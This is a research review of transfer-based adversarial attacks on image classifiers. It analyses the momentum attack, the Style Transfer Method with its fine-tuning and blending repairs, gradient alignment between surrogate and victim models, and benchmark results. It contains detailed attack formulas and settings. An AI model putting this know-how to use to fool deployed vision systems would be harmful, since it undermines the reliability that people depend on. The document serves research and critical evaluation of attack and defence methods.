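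Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested the link between shape bias and robustness more directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). According to Gavrikov and Keuper's summary, they designed an augmentation that increased shape bias without improving robustness to corruption. This suggests that shape bias alone isn't enough to produce robustness. The result concerns corrupted photographs, so it doesn't settle the matter for drawings.

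Gavrikov and Keuper looked at both. They held the architecture and the source of training data fixed, using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside images, and ran every test with the same software and image processing. The training method was what varied. Five of their 48 networks show why shape bias is a poor guide:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
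|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.1% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| SIN alone | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

NoisyMix raised shape bias only slightly but beat SIN training on every test in the table. Strong adversarial training more than tripled shape bias but made the network worse on every test shown.

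Among the networks without adversarial training, higher shape bias correlated moderately with better accuracy on new domains, but not with better accuracy on corrupted images. The new-domain score was an average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and SIN. SIN removes the original texture by design, so part of the correlation may come from SIN alone. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on new domains rose with shape bias until shape bias reached about 0.5, then fell.

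More data can also help without changing shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested another ResNet-50, trained with 100 million extra images from the web. It generally did better than the original, but its shape bias was the same, at 0.21.

Variety in the training images explains these results more easily. NoisyMix, DeepAugment and stylization all show the same object with many different surfaces. Somavarapu and colleagues did about as well on PACS with styles from the other training domains as with a separate collection of paintings. They also found that their networks became better at recognising shape while staying about as good at recognising texture. Stylization apparently added a skill, but the shape-bias score would also rise if the networks had only become worse at recognising texture.

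Using shape may still help networks recognize drawings, because shape bias may be a bad measure of how much they use it. Stylized training barely improved networks on Doshi and colleagues' rearranged tiles, and Lu and colleagues found that a network trained on stylized images still grouped the IllusionBench pictures by scene instead of by hidden shape. Lu and colleagues' own networks grouped them by shape. Testing those networks on ImageNet-Sketch would help show whether using shape improves accuracy on drawings, because their training encourages the use of large shapes without giving objects new textures.

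## Why would a misread stylized image give an attacker a poor gradient?

An adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier, is easiest to compute from that classifier's own gradients, but an attacker often doesn't have the classifier. The attacker can instead compute the example on a surrogate model they have full access to, then try it on the victim model, the one they want to fool. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this a transfer-based attack in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred such methods.

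The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. This includes mistakes the victim would have made anyway. ResNet-50 misclassified 16.7% of the unaltered test images that Ge and colleagues used, so a success rate of 17% against it would be almost no evidence that the attack worked.

### The iterative attack with momentum

The attacker tries to raise the surrogate's loss $J(x,y)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ the true label. The input gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the direction of pixel change that raises the loss fastest. The simplest method takes one step, moving every pixel value up or down by the maximum allowed amount $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its gradient. A stronger method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

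Small steps fool the surrogate more reliably but may transfer worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used the network Inception-v3 as a surrogate. The one-step method fooled it 72.3% of the time and a similar victim, Inception-v4, 28.2% of the time. The iterative method scored 100% and 22.8%. They suggest that small steps climb to a peak in the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate, much as a network can overfit its training data. Their remedy was to accumulate gradients from step to step:

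$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. The clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Typical settings are $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 1.6$ on the 0 to 255 scale, with $\mu = 1$ and ten steps. Gradients vary a lot in size between steps, so dividing each one by the sum of its absolute values gives them similar weight.

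Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient is 0.3 at one step and −0.1 at the next. The plain iterative method raises the pixel's value and then lowers it. With momentum, the accumulated gradients are 0.3 and 0.2, so the value keeps rising. In the experiment above, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%.

Overfitting may not be the only reason the plain method transfers badly. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) kept the step size fixed and ran the method for longer. Its transfer improved and eventually surpassed that of the one-step method. They attribute part of the plain method's initially poor transfer to the smaller total change that a short run makes to the image.

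### Why attackers use altered copies

Another way to avoid fitting one surrogate too closely is to average gradients over several altered copies of the image. Ge and colleagues borrow an analogy from Lin and colleagues, who compare making an adversarial example to training a network. The pixel changes correspond to the weights, success on an unseen victim model corresponds to accuracy on new data, and the altered copies correspond to data augmentation. A change that raises the loss only at one exact size and position probably reflects a quirk of the surrogate, and averaging tends to remove it.

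Even simple alterations to the image work quite well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack with a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. Randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient raised these figures to 71.0% and 27.5%.

Ge and colleagues use stylized copies because they hope a wider range of domains will help further. At each of ten steps, their method makes 20 copies of the current adversarial image in random styles. It blends each copy half and half with the original photograph, adds noise, and computes the surrogate's gradient on the result. It then uses the average of the 20 gradients in the momentum formula.

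Ge and colleagues blend each stylized copy with the original image and fine-tune their style network to reduce the effect of domain bias. They argue that a stylized copy may mislead the surrogate, leading to "imprecise" gradients and a weaker attack. But they don't define "imprecise", and their tables report classification accuracy and attack success, not gradient direction.

One kind of imprecision affects the gradient from every copy, whether or not the surrogate classifies the copy correctly. The published algorithm calculates each gradient for the pixels of the blended copy, then applies it to the adversarial image. An exact calculation would also account for how the style network transforms changes to the adversarial image. The question is whether misclassifying the copy makes this approximation worse.

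### What the loss function implies

The mathematics gives part of an answer. Let $z_i$ be the surrogate's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class. Write $y$ as a list with 1 for the true class $c$ and 0 for all the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

$$J = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i.$$

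The gradient with respect to the class scores is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the true label. Following it lowers the true class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's predicted probability. The gradient's components sum to zero.

A surrogate with only three possible classes might classify one copy of a king penguin photograph correctly but classify a second copy, in a patchwork style, as a quilt.

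| | King penguin (true) | Albatross | Quilt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read: probabilities | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | |
| Correctly read: score gradient | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Misread: probabilities | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | |
| Misread: score gradient | −0.99 | +0.09 | +0.90 | 1.34 |

The misread copy's gradient points in a different direction from the correctly read copy's and is about 9.5 times as long. On the correctly read copy, the attack replaces penguin with albatross, the most plausible mistake. On the misread copy, about 91% of the upward push goes to quilt, a class that only the style suggested.

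A gradient's length matters because Ge and colleagues average the raw gradients and normalise only the result. If the gradients' lengths had the same ratio at the pixels as at the scores, two misread copies out of 20 would contribute slightly more length than the other 18 together. Before fine-tuning and blending, the Inception-v3 surrogate misread about six in ten stylized images. At that rate, 12 of the 20 copies would be misread, and under the same assumption they would supply about 93% of the total length. Normalising each gradient before averaging would cut their share to 60%.

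These numbers are only an illustration. Real classifiers have 1,000 classes, and the attacker changes pixels, not scores. The pixel gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}(p-y),$$

where $\partial z/\partial x$, the network's Jacobian, records how much each score responds to each pixel. The Jacobian differs from copy to copy. It could shrink the misread copy's gradient or enlarge it, and it could turn two similar score gradients into very different pixel gradients.

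The imbalance in gradient lengths should also fade as the attack proceeds, so any harm it does should be greatest in the early steps. Once the adversarial image fools the surrogate, the surrogate will probably misread most copies of it too. When the true class has a probability near zero, the score gradient always has a length between 1 and 1.41, so no copy can dominate by much.

### What "imprecise" could mean

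"Misread" could mean that the surrogate gives the stylized copy a wrong label. Researchers can measure this as accuracy on the copies, but they can infer little about the gradient from it. The attacker uses the true label in the loss, whatever the surrogate predicts. The attack also aims to make the surrogate answer wrongly, and it normally keeps computing gradients after it succeeds.

A more useful meaning is that the gradient points in a poor direction for fooling the victim. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, show how to measure this. Let $J_s$ be the surrogate's loss and $J_v$ the victim's. If the attacker takes a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by approximately

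$$\Delta J_v \approx \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla J_v\rVert_2\,\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\nabla J_s^{\top}\,\nabla J_v}{\lVert\nabla J_s\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla J_v\rVert_2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 makes the step as effective as one computed on the victim itself. At 0.5 it is half as effective, and at 0 it has no effect to this approximation. The size of the victim's own gradient matters too, so some victims are easier to fool whatever the surrogate.

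For attacks that use only the sign of each component, the measure is slightly different. It is the share of the victim's gradient on which the signs agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If the victim's gradient at three pixels is 3, −2 and 1 and the attack moves them up, down and down, the step achieves $(3+2-1)/6$, or two thirds, of the best possible increase.

To test whether misread stylized copies give poorer gradients, a researcher could measure the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient on each copy and the victim's gradient on the original photograph. If they do, the similarity should be lower for misread copies than for correctly classified ones. Since the attack follows the average gradient across copies, the researcher could also measure that average's similarity to the victim's gradient with and without the misread copies.

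### Does alignment predict transfer?

Demontis and colleagues tested their measure on handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware, using several types of classifier. Better-aligned pairs of models had more similar adversarial changes. On the digits, attacking through a better-aligned surrogate also caused an error closer to that from attacking the victim directly. Both problems have only two classes and are much simpler than ImageNet. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that, on ImageNet, training models to have less similar gradients made attacks transfer less well between them. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), cosine similarity was an almost perfect predictor of transfer between different arrangements of one defence.

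Changing a surrogate's gradients can also flatten its loss surface, which earlier studies had linked to better transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes a surrogate adjusted to agree better with other models. Its adversarial examples transferred better, but its loss surface had also become flatter, so improved alignment may explain only part of the gain.

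Attacks can transfer between networks even when the cosine between their gradients is close to zero. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, yet untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, transferred well. They started with 100 images that every network classified correctly. After they altered each image with a single gradient step computed on ResNet-152, VGG-16 classified only 20% of them correctly.

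Part of the explanation may be the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Even a cosine of 0.05 would be nearly 20 times that. Liu and colleagues also made fairly large changes to the images, and a formula based on small steps is unreliable for such changes. Cosines are therefore more useful for comparing copies of the same image than for judging one gradient on its own.

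The surrogate's predictions affect how well its gradients align with the victim's. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and found that the two gradients drifted apart after the first few steps of an iterative attack. When they replaced the surrogate's $p-y$ with the victim's and left the rest of the gradient calculation alone, transfer improved markedly, especially in the early steps. Replacing the record of which later units were active, which is part of the Jacobian, also helped, and by the end of the attack it helped slightly more than replacing $p-y$.

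This is the closest support for the claim in the research on alignment. An adversarial image usually fools the surrogate more than the victim, so the surrogate's $p-y$ reflects a mistake the victim hasn't made. A misread stylized copy creates a similar mismatch from the start. However, Li and colleagues compared two networks on the same image, while the claim concerns one network on a stylized copy and another on the original.

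It may also matter which wrong class's score the gradient raises. According to *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022), when an attack computed on the victim itself succeeds, the victim usually assigns the image to one of a few top-ranked wrong classes. The paper's method queries the victim to find these classes and changes the surrogate's loss to favour them. For a penguin photograph, these classes are probably other birds, so a gradient that mostly raises the score for "quilt" would be less useful than one that raises the score for "albatross".

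### Disagreement between copies

"Imprecise" could also mean that the gradients vary widely from copy to copy. Wang and colleagues note that transforming the image adds variance to the gradient and that averaging over several copies reduces it. If each gradient is a useful common direction plus an independent error, averaging $n$ copies shrinks the error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 4.5 for 20 copies.

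Averaging gradients over stylized copies of an image can't remove an error that the copies share. If most styles made the surrogate classify the image as a quilt, the average gradient would still push towards "quilt", however many copies the attacker used. Poor alignment is therefore a different problem from high variance. Gradients that agree closely can all point the wrong way, and averaging can give a useful direction even when they disagree a great deal.

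### Could a misread copy still help the attack?

The main objection to the claim is that a misread copy may still contain useful information about features that many models share. Suppose the surrogate classifies a stylized penguin as a quilt but still detects its beak. Lowering the penguin score may then involve disrupting the beak, which the victim model may also rely on.

The formula for the score gradient partly supports the objection. Any two such gradients with the same true class have a cosine of at least 0.5, however different the predictions. The true-class component has size $1-p_c$. The other components add up to $1-p_c$, so their combined length is at most that, and the whole gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as its true-class component. Both gradients lower the true-class score, and the other classes add no negative terms to their dot product, so the cosine is at least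 $1/(\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2})$. For the two penguin copies it is 0.57. Misreading alone can't turn the score gradient by more than 60 degrees, so a larger disagreement at the pixels would have to come from the Jacobian.

Random styles may also produce different mistakes that partly cancel when their gradients are averaged. If ten misread copies like the one in the table each put their 0.90 on a different wrong class, the average score gradient is still −0.99 for penguin, but only +0.09 for each of those ten classes. Following that gradient mostly lowers the penguin score without raising any one wrong class much.

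That can be an effective direction. Zhang and colleagues designed a loss whose score gradient lowers the true class and raises all the others equally, and it pushed the true class further down the victim's ranking than ordinary cross-entropy did. This seems to conflict with the advice to favour the victim's most likely wrong classes, but that advice has a somewhat different aim, which is to get some other class above the true class rather than to push the true class far down the ranking.

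There is also evidence that images from other domains can help to attack photographs. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced an attack that trains a network to generate adversarial changes. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the generator can learn from paintings or cartoons and then produce changes that transfer to ImageNet. This is only loosely comparable to averaging gradients for one image, because the generator learns from many. More directly, Ge and colleagues found that even uncorrected stylized copies made their attack somewhat more successful than it was with none.

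The objection is weaker when stylization has destroyed the features. If brushstrokes have covered the beak and eye, the image contains little evidence of a penguin for the attack to disrupt, and the surrogate's gradient may mostly reflect brushstrokes that the original photograph doesn't contain. The surrogate may misread both this copy and one with a visible beak, so an attacker can't tell from its accuracy which copy gives the more useful gradient.

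## Do attacks improve when stylized images stay recognisable?

Ge and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their attack, the Style Transfer Method (STM), computes gradients on stylized copies after two repairs that make the copies easier for ordinary classifiers to recognise. They measured classification accuracy and attack success without the repairs, with the first, and with both. Each repair improved both figures. But stylized copies helped the attack even without repairs, when the surrogate misread most of them, so recognisability can't fully explain why they help.

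"Recognisable" here means recognisable to the classifiers. The method assumes that people can still tell what a stylized copy shows.

### The two repairs

The first repair changes the network that produces the stylized images. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, all of which neural networks could already classify correctly. For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, the style network $ST$ made a copy in a style set by a random vector $z$. Four classifiers (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) then classified the copy, and the fine-tuning reduced their average loss:

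$$L(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} J_k\big(ST(x,z),\,y\big),$$

where $J_k$ is the cross-entropy loss of classifier $k$. Only the style network's weights changed. The classifiers were ready-made, and the code that Ge, Shang and colleagues (2023) released downloads the ordinary ones from a public package. They therefore keep all of their domain bias. Training on Stylized-ImageNet adapts a classifier to new styles, whereas this repair adapts the styles to existing classifiers.

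The loss has no term that rewards strong or varied styles, so fine-tuning could lower it just by making the style network change each photograph less. The paper doesn't report how strong the styles were after fine-tuning.

The second repair is the blend with the original photograph $x$, where $x_s$ is the stylized copy and $r$ is random noise:

$$\bar{x} = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)\,x_s + r.$$

The mixing ratio $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the noise can move each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. If a pixel has the value 200 in the photograph and 80 in the stylized copy, the blended value is 140, and the noise can shift it to between 108 and 172.

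### Accuracy on the copies

Ge and colleagues tested six networks on 1,000 images and on three stylized versions of them:

| Images | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.1% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 91.45% |
| Stylized | 38.2% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 30.52% |
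| Stylized, after fine-tuning | 61.0% | 67.0% | 72.5% | 27.7% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 50.55% |
| Stylized, after fine-tuning and blending | 88.2% | 92.2% | 95.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.6% | 81.57% |

Stylization lowered the networks' accuracy by an average of 60.9 points. Fine-tuning recovered 20.0 of those points and blending another 31.0, leaving accuracy about ten points lower than on the original images.

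The loss of accuracy on the unrepaired copies varied a lot between networks. Inception-ResNet-v2 kept half of its accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept only about a seventh. An attacker using ResNet-50 as a surrogate would therefore start with far more misread copies than one using Inception-ResNet-v2. Even after both repairs, ResNet-50 misread almost a third of the images.

The fine-tuning used four classifiers, but not Inception-ResNet-v2 or ResNet-50. The accuracy of these two still rose by 22.8 and 16.1 points, an average of 19.5, compared with 20.3 for the other four. The fine-tuning evidently didn't just exploit quirks of the four networks it used. However, the two have similar architectures to the other four, and a vision transformer might have gained less.

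### Attack success

For the attack experiment, Ge and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and added noise to the copies in every version. Three of the six victims were ordinary networks. The other three, marked "ens" below, were adversarially trained with examples computed on several networks. The last column is the mean of the six success rates.

| Copies used for the gradient | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3 ens3 | Inception-v3 ens4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 ens | Mean |
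|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stylized | 49.7% | 47.1% | 61.9% | 22.3% | 23.4% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Stylized | 57.8% | 55.3% | 64.7% | 36.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 44.6% |
| Stylized, after fine-tuning | 71.9% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 26.0% | 55.4% |
| Stylized, after fine-tuning and blending | 90.8% | 90.1% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 74.3% |

Every change raised the attack success rate against every victim model. On average, stylization added 8.7 points, fine-tuning 10.8 and blending 19.0. The smallest gain, 2.8 points from stylization against ResNet-101, could be partly chance because the test used only 1,000 images, but the other gains were much larger.

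The fine-tuning used two of the victim classifiers, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, which could have given the attack an unfair advantage. This seems to have made little difference. Fine-tuning raised success by 14.1 points against Inception-v4 and 7.6 against ResNet-101, but by 15.0 against Inception-ResNet-v2, which wasn't used in the fine-tuning.

### Variety and the correct label

Ge and colleagues say these results support their view that stylized copies help more when the classifiers still recognise them. The results for the three stylized versions fit that view. As Inception-v3's accuracy on the copies rose from 38.2% to 61.0% and then 88.2%, the mean attack success rate rose from 44.6% to 55.4% and then 74.3%.

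The unstylized copies don't fit the same pattern. Inception-v3 recognised the original images 95.1% of the time, more often than any stylized version, yet they gave the weakest attack. Plain stylization made the surrogate misread more than half of the images it had classified correctly, and the attack still improved. Success therefore depends on more than how often the surrogate recognises the copies.

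Inception-v3's accuracy differed by only 6.9 points between the first and last versions, but the attack's success rate more than doubled. Something other than recognisability must account for most of that increase, most likely the variety of the copies. Twenty noisy copies of one photograph share its colours and textures, so their gradients probably share many of the surrogate's quirks. Gradients from twenty copies in different styles should share fewer, so averaging can remove more of them.

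Variety alone doesn't explain the results either. All three stylized versions used random styles, and blending every copy with the same photograph must have made the copies more alike, yet the two repairs together raised the mean success rate by nearly 30 points. The results best fit the explanation that varied copies help the attack, and help more when the surrogate still labels them correctly. The misleading score gradients derived in the previous section may be one reason the label matters.

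The relative benefit of new styles and recognisability seems to depend on the victim. Against the ordinary networks, stylization without fine-tuning added an average of 6.4 points, and fine-tuning added another 12.2. Against the adversarially trained networks, stylization added 11.0 and fine-tuning 9.3. For those victims, new styles helped slightly more than making the stylized images easier to recognise, although blending helped more than either.

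### Comparison with other altered copies

Ge and colleagues also attacked the same six victim models using the same surrogate but other ways of altering the image. The means are below.

| Alteration | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Resizing and padding | 46.9% |
| Mixing in images from other classes (Admix) | 54.8% |
| Random changes to the image's frequencies (S²IM) | 66.9% |
| STM with both repairs | 74.3% |

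Without repairs, stylization scored 44.6%, slightly worse than resizing and padding the photograph. With fine-tuning alone, it did about as well as Admix. Stylizing images therefore offers little advantage over simpler alterations until the surrogate can recognise most of the stylized images.

The frequency method complicates the link between recognisability and attack success. It breaks the image into wave patterns, randomly strengthens or weakens them, and rebuilds the picture. Ge and colleagues say this changes images significantly and shifts their meaning, and so should produce imprecise gradients. Yet it was the best of the rival methods. Ge and colleagues didn't report how accurately the surrogate classified the rebuilt images, so the results don't show whether these were harder to recognise than the stylized ones.

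Results with other surrogates don't clearly show that recognisability helps either. STM beat the frequency method by 7.5 points when the surrogate was Inception-v3, 5.3 with Inception-ResNet-v2, 3.6 with ResNet-101 and 1.7 with Inception-v4. The lead wasn't consistently larger for surrogates that recognised more of the copies, as it should be if recognisable copies were the main source of STM's advantage. Inception-v4 had the smallest lead even though it recognised 92.2% of the fully repaired copies, compared with 70.2% for ResNet-101. Four surrogates are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since they differ in other ways.

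*StyLess* (2023) inserts a normalisation layer into the surrogate to vary its style features, and reports that this need not reduce the surrogate's accuracy. Attacking both the altered and unaltered versions of the network improved transfer. Although the method changes the model rather than the input image, this result also fits the idea that varied styles help when the model still recognises the object.

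### What else the repairs change

Blending restores the correct label, but it also weakens the style. In the earlier example, ignoring the noise, the stylized pixel differed from the original by 120 before blending and by 60 afterwards. A blended copy is closer to the photograph the attacker wants to alter, so its gradient may be more useful for that photograph whether or not the surrogate classifies the copy correctly. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect if it makes the style network change images less.

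Blending may also weaken the perturbation that the surrogate receives, because only the stylized half of each blend comes from the current adversarial image. If the attack has raised a pixel by 16 and the style network preserves that change, the blend contains a change of only 8.

This could help for reasons unrelated to style. Li and colleagues' perturbation-decay method, which uses no stylized images, mixes the internal features of clean and adversarial images, and it performed well in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A useful control for STM would be to blend the clean photograph with an unstylized copy of the current adversarial image. If that gave much of the 19-point gain, the correct label on the stylized copies would matter less than it appears to.

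The experiment also leaves out blending without fine-tuning, so it can't show how much fine-tuning contributes once the copies are blended. The gains from the two repairs may partly overlap. All reported results use a mixing ratio of 0.5. Testing a range of ratios would show how the attack changes as the copies lose style and become easier to recognise. If variety and a recognisable label both matter, success should peak between full style and none.

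A cleaner test of whether misclassification harms the attack would keep the repairs fixed. The attacker could generate many blended copies, then run one attack with only the copies the surrogate classifies correctly and another with only those it misclassifies. The two sets would need similar amounts of visible change, because strongly altered copies are more likely to be misclassified. If the attack using correctly classified copies still transferred better, that would be much stronger evidence that misclassification itself is harmful.

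The accuracy figures also apply to the copies before the attack has changed anything. When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, STM eventually fools it on 99.9% of images, so the 88.2% accuracy is most relevant to the first few of the ten steps.

Since Ge and colleagues didn't measure gradient direction, their explanation that the repairs work by making the gradients more precise remains an inference.

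### The test images and networks

The 1,000 test images were unusually easy for these networks. They come from a collection made for a 2017 competition, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The organisers gathered images that hadn't appeared in public datasets, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This procedure favours images that an ImageNet classifier already gets right.

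The scores show this effect. Inception-ResNet-v2 classified all 1,000 originals correctly, so the organisers may have used that network, or a very similar one, to choose the labels. ResNet-101 scored 85.4%, whereas openEuler's *python pretrainedmodels*, a copy of the package's documentation, lists the network's usual top-1 accuracy as 77.4%. On more typical photographs, the surrogate would misread more originals and probably more stylized copies.

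*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images, rejects this collection partly because some of its pictures carry watermarks or look altered. It also warns about counting attacks as successful on images the victim already misread. ResNet-101 misread 14.6% of the originals. Such images affect the success rates themselves more than the differences between versions, because every test uses the same images. Inception-ResNet-v2 misread none of the originals, and attacks on it followed the same pattern, with success rates rising from 47.1% to 55.3%, 70.3% and 90.1%.

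All the networks in the experiment date from 2017 or earlier, and none is a vision transformer. STM still works on newer networks. Its average success rate was 73.0% in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compared with 38.3% for the plain momentum attack. But that benchmark tests only the complete method, so it is unknown whether stylization, fine-tuning and blending would contribute in the same proportions against newer networks.

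## Do other attacks support the gradient explanation?

Other attacks give the gradient explanation some support but don't confirm it. StyLess, an attack that changes the style of the surrogate's internal features, gets weaker when those changes make the surrogate much worse at classifying clean images. But several attacks that preserve a photograph's colours and textures perform as well as STM or better. Other attacks learn from paintings and comics, so an unfamiliar domain doesn't by itself make a gradient useless.

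### Attacks that keep the photograph's style

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran the attacks below with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested the adversarial examples on 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, seven other ordinary networks (four of them transformers) and five defences, such as adversarial training and methods that clean an image before classifying it. Their averages include ResNet-50, which these attacks fool at least 97% of the time, so the last two columns use their results to give separate averages for the seven other ordinary networks and the five defences.

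| Attack | What it does to the image | All 13 models | 7 ordinary victims | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | Nothing | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Admix | Mixes in a little of an image from another class | 56.6% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| Frequency method | Randomly rescales the image's frequencies | 68.7% | 75.6% | 53.1% |
| STM | Blends in stylized copies | 73.0% | 79.3% | 59.3% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
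| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

BSR cuts the photograph into blocks and rearranges them without changing the colours or textures within each block, yet it does slightly better than STM overall. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T, which draws transformations from a fixed pool and adjusts the probability of choosing each one as the attack proceeds. Changing the style is therefore only one way to add useful variety, and not the most effective one in this benchmark.

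Geometric transformations alone can add a good deal of variety. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) studies attacks that aim for one particular wrong class. Shearing, shifting, rotating and flipping the image improved transfer so much that the method searches only combinations of such operations.

Stylization may still have a particular advantage against defences. STM trails BSR by 5.2 points on ordinary networks but leads it by 5.0 on defended ones. Ge and colleagues also found that plain stylization helped more against adversarially trained victims than against ordinary ones.

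MEF computes gradients at slightly altered copies of the current adversarial image and searches for a region where the loss is high and fairly flat, so that small changes don't undo the attack. The copies presumably all look like the same photograph, yet MEF averages 77.5%, more than STM. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack too directly, because an attacker can combine them. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that STM succeeds mainly because it leaves the photographic domain.

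Wang and Ge, who helped write the benchmark, also worked on STM, and Wang worked on Admix and BSR as well. They don't seem to have favoured their own methods, since another group's attack came first by a wide margin.

### More gradients or better ones?

OPS's lead may come as much from the number of gradients it computes as from their quality. At each step, a variant of OPS in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) computes one gradient on the current image, then another for every pairing of a random perturbation with a transformation. Five perturbations and four transformations, for example, would give 21 gradients per step. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks gain strength by computing more gradients, which takes more computation, and they ask researchers to report that computation in future studies.

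Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, gave every attack the same number of transformed copies. They compared OPS with SIA, which splits the image into blocks and transforms each block differently. In the benchmark, OPS leads SIA by 20.1 points. With 21 copies each, OPS's average lead on unseen victims was 2.1 points with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 7.8 with ResNet-101, but OPS trailed by 9.0 points with Inception-v3. The victims differ from those in the benchmark, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large lead clearly isn't a fixed property of the transformations.

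Using more copies also makes a single method much more effective. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, OPS fooled the transformer PiT 51.6% of the time with 10 copies and 77.1% with 101. This fits the idea that averaging removes errors specific to individual copies, but it doesn't show whether misread copies contribute larger errors than the rest.

### Does the surrogate still recognise the transformed copies?

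If the gradient explanation holds for attacks in general, the best transformations should be those that vary the image while leaving it recognisable to the surrogate. The benchmark can't test this, because Wang and colleagues report attack success but not the surrogate's accuracy on the transformed copies.

Other attacks provide some indirect evidence. Admix keeps the added image faint, which probably preserves the original label most of the time. BSR's copies may be easier for a classifier to recognise than they look. Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 handled a shuffled 3 × 3 grid well but a 6 × 6 one badly, so recognition depends heavily on block size.

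*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) introduced PAM, an attack designed to control how much of the image's meaning survives. PAM blends the image with plain colours, chosen from 27 candidates (three levels for each of the three colour channels), and a small predictor estimates how much of the image the blend should keep. In the benchmark, PAM averages 55.8%, against 47.9% for SIM, an older attack that only rescales the image's pixel values. The extra colours could account for this gain as easily as the predictor could, and PAM is still far behind BSR, which has no such safeguard.

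Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, looked at heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's answer. In their examples, resizing and padding, Admix and several other transformations hardly changed ResNet-18's heatmap. BSR changed it a lot, but often moved the marked region off the object. Their method, CWT, enlarges each block by up to 30% and rotates only some of the blocks, so different copies bring out different parts of the object. They report that it transfers better than BSR and the other methods they compared it with.

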